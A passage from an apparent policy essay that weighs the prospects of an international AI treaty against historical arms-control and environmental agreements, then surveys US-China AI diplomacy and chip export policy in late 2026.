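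The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Defectors eventually revealed the programme. The treaty survived partly because the weapons gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, so the United States had little reason to restart its own programme. If cheating on an AI treaty might give a country a decisive lead, the others could not tolerate a violation as easily.

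The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the most successful of these agreements. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. Members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, much as the draft AI treaty would restrict trade in chips. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. Scientists could detect the cheating by measuring the gas in the air, and manufacturers could stop using it cheaply because they had substitutes.

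Human cloning has no comparable treaty. The United Nations passed a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, and the United States has no federal law against cloning a person. Even so, nobody is known to have done it, although scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. Countries lost little by giving it up, since any benefits would have come slowly.

How much the parties had to give up seems to explain these results better than how many parties there were. Two governments failed to agree about the bomb, while nearly 200 gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The closest precedent for a few rivals limiting something they valued highly may be the Washington Naval Treaty, under which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. It lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan decided to leave. An AI agreement that lasted as long might satisfy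 Carlsmith, but it would be too short for anyone who thinks the problem needs a generation.

Agreements can also fail for reasons unrelated to the technology. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and gave Western support for Ukraine as its main reason. When a treaty has only two parties, either of them can end it during a quarrel about something else.

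Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judges it harder to control on most of them. AI is valuable to companies as well as armies, its civilian and military uses are hard to separate, and leading the field brings prestige, whereas using chemical weapons brings disgrace. He also says AI has no close substitutes. The prospects for control are better on entry barriers, which are still high at the frontier, and partly better on verification, since inspectors can observe large data centres but not software.

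These are one author's judgements about AI as a whole. A treaty that stopped only the largest training runs would leave older models available, but they would be a poor substitute for a country seeking a military lead.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The American government has shown that it can quickly stop one of its own companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Amir notes that Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and that the company said the vulnerability that worried officials could already be reproduced in rival systems. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. The episode is good evidence that Washington has the power to enforce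 a treaty at home, but weak evidence that it would use this power against all its leading companies for years.

Neither the United States nor China has proposed anything like the draft treaty. Before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought cooperation on its most dangerous risks was possible. During the visit, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

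The two governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The American announcement refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI. The American wording therefore does not mean that the two countries have begun negotiating about superintelligence in Carlsmith's sense.

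In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries also expected to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

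These steps closely resemble what Amir recommends in place of a pause. He thinks a pause among the few countries able to build frontier AI would fail because each would suspect the others of cheating, and he argues that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". He prefers measures that help a country whatever its rivals do, such as a crisis hotline and human control over lethal force. A general has good reason to keep his own machines from starting a war even if the enemy does not do the same. But inspectors could count chips even if they could not inspect a model, so Amir's objection to a pause is weaker against limits on large training runs than against limits on research.

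Scher and colleagues would also begin with measures that build confidence, then move to inspections and limits. The dialogue and the incident channel could be a start, though governments that never intended to limit anything might have agreed to them too.

American chip policy makes a treaty harder to reach. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute remained unresolved afterwards. The draft treaty penalizes countries that stay out by denying them access to chips. Washington is already imposing much of that penalty on China, whose agreement it would need most. This gives China another reason to build a supply chain that no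 treaty partner could cut off.
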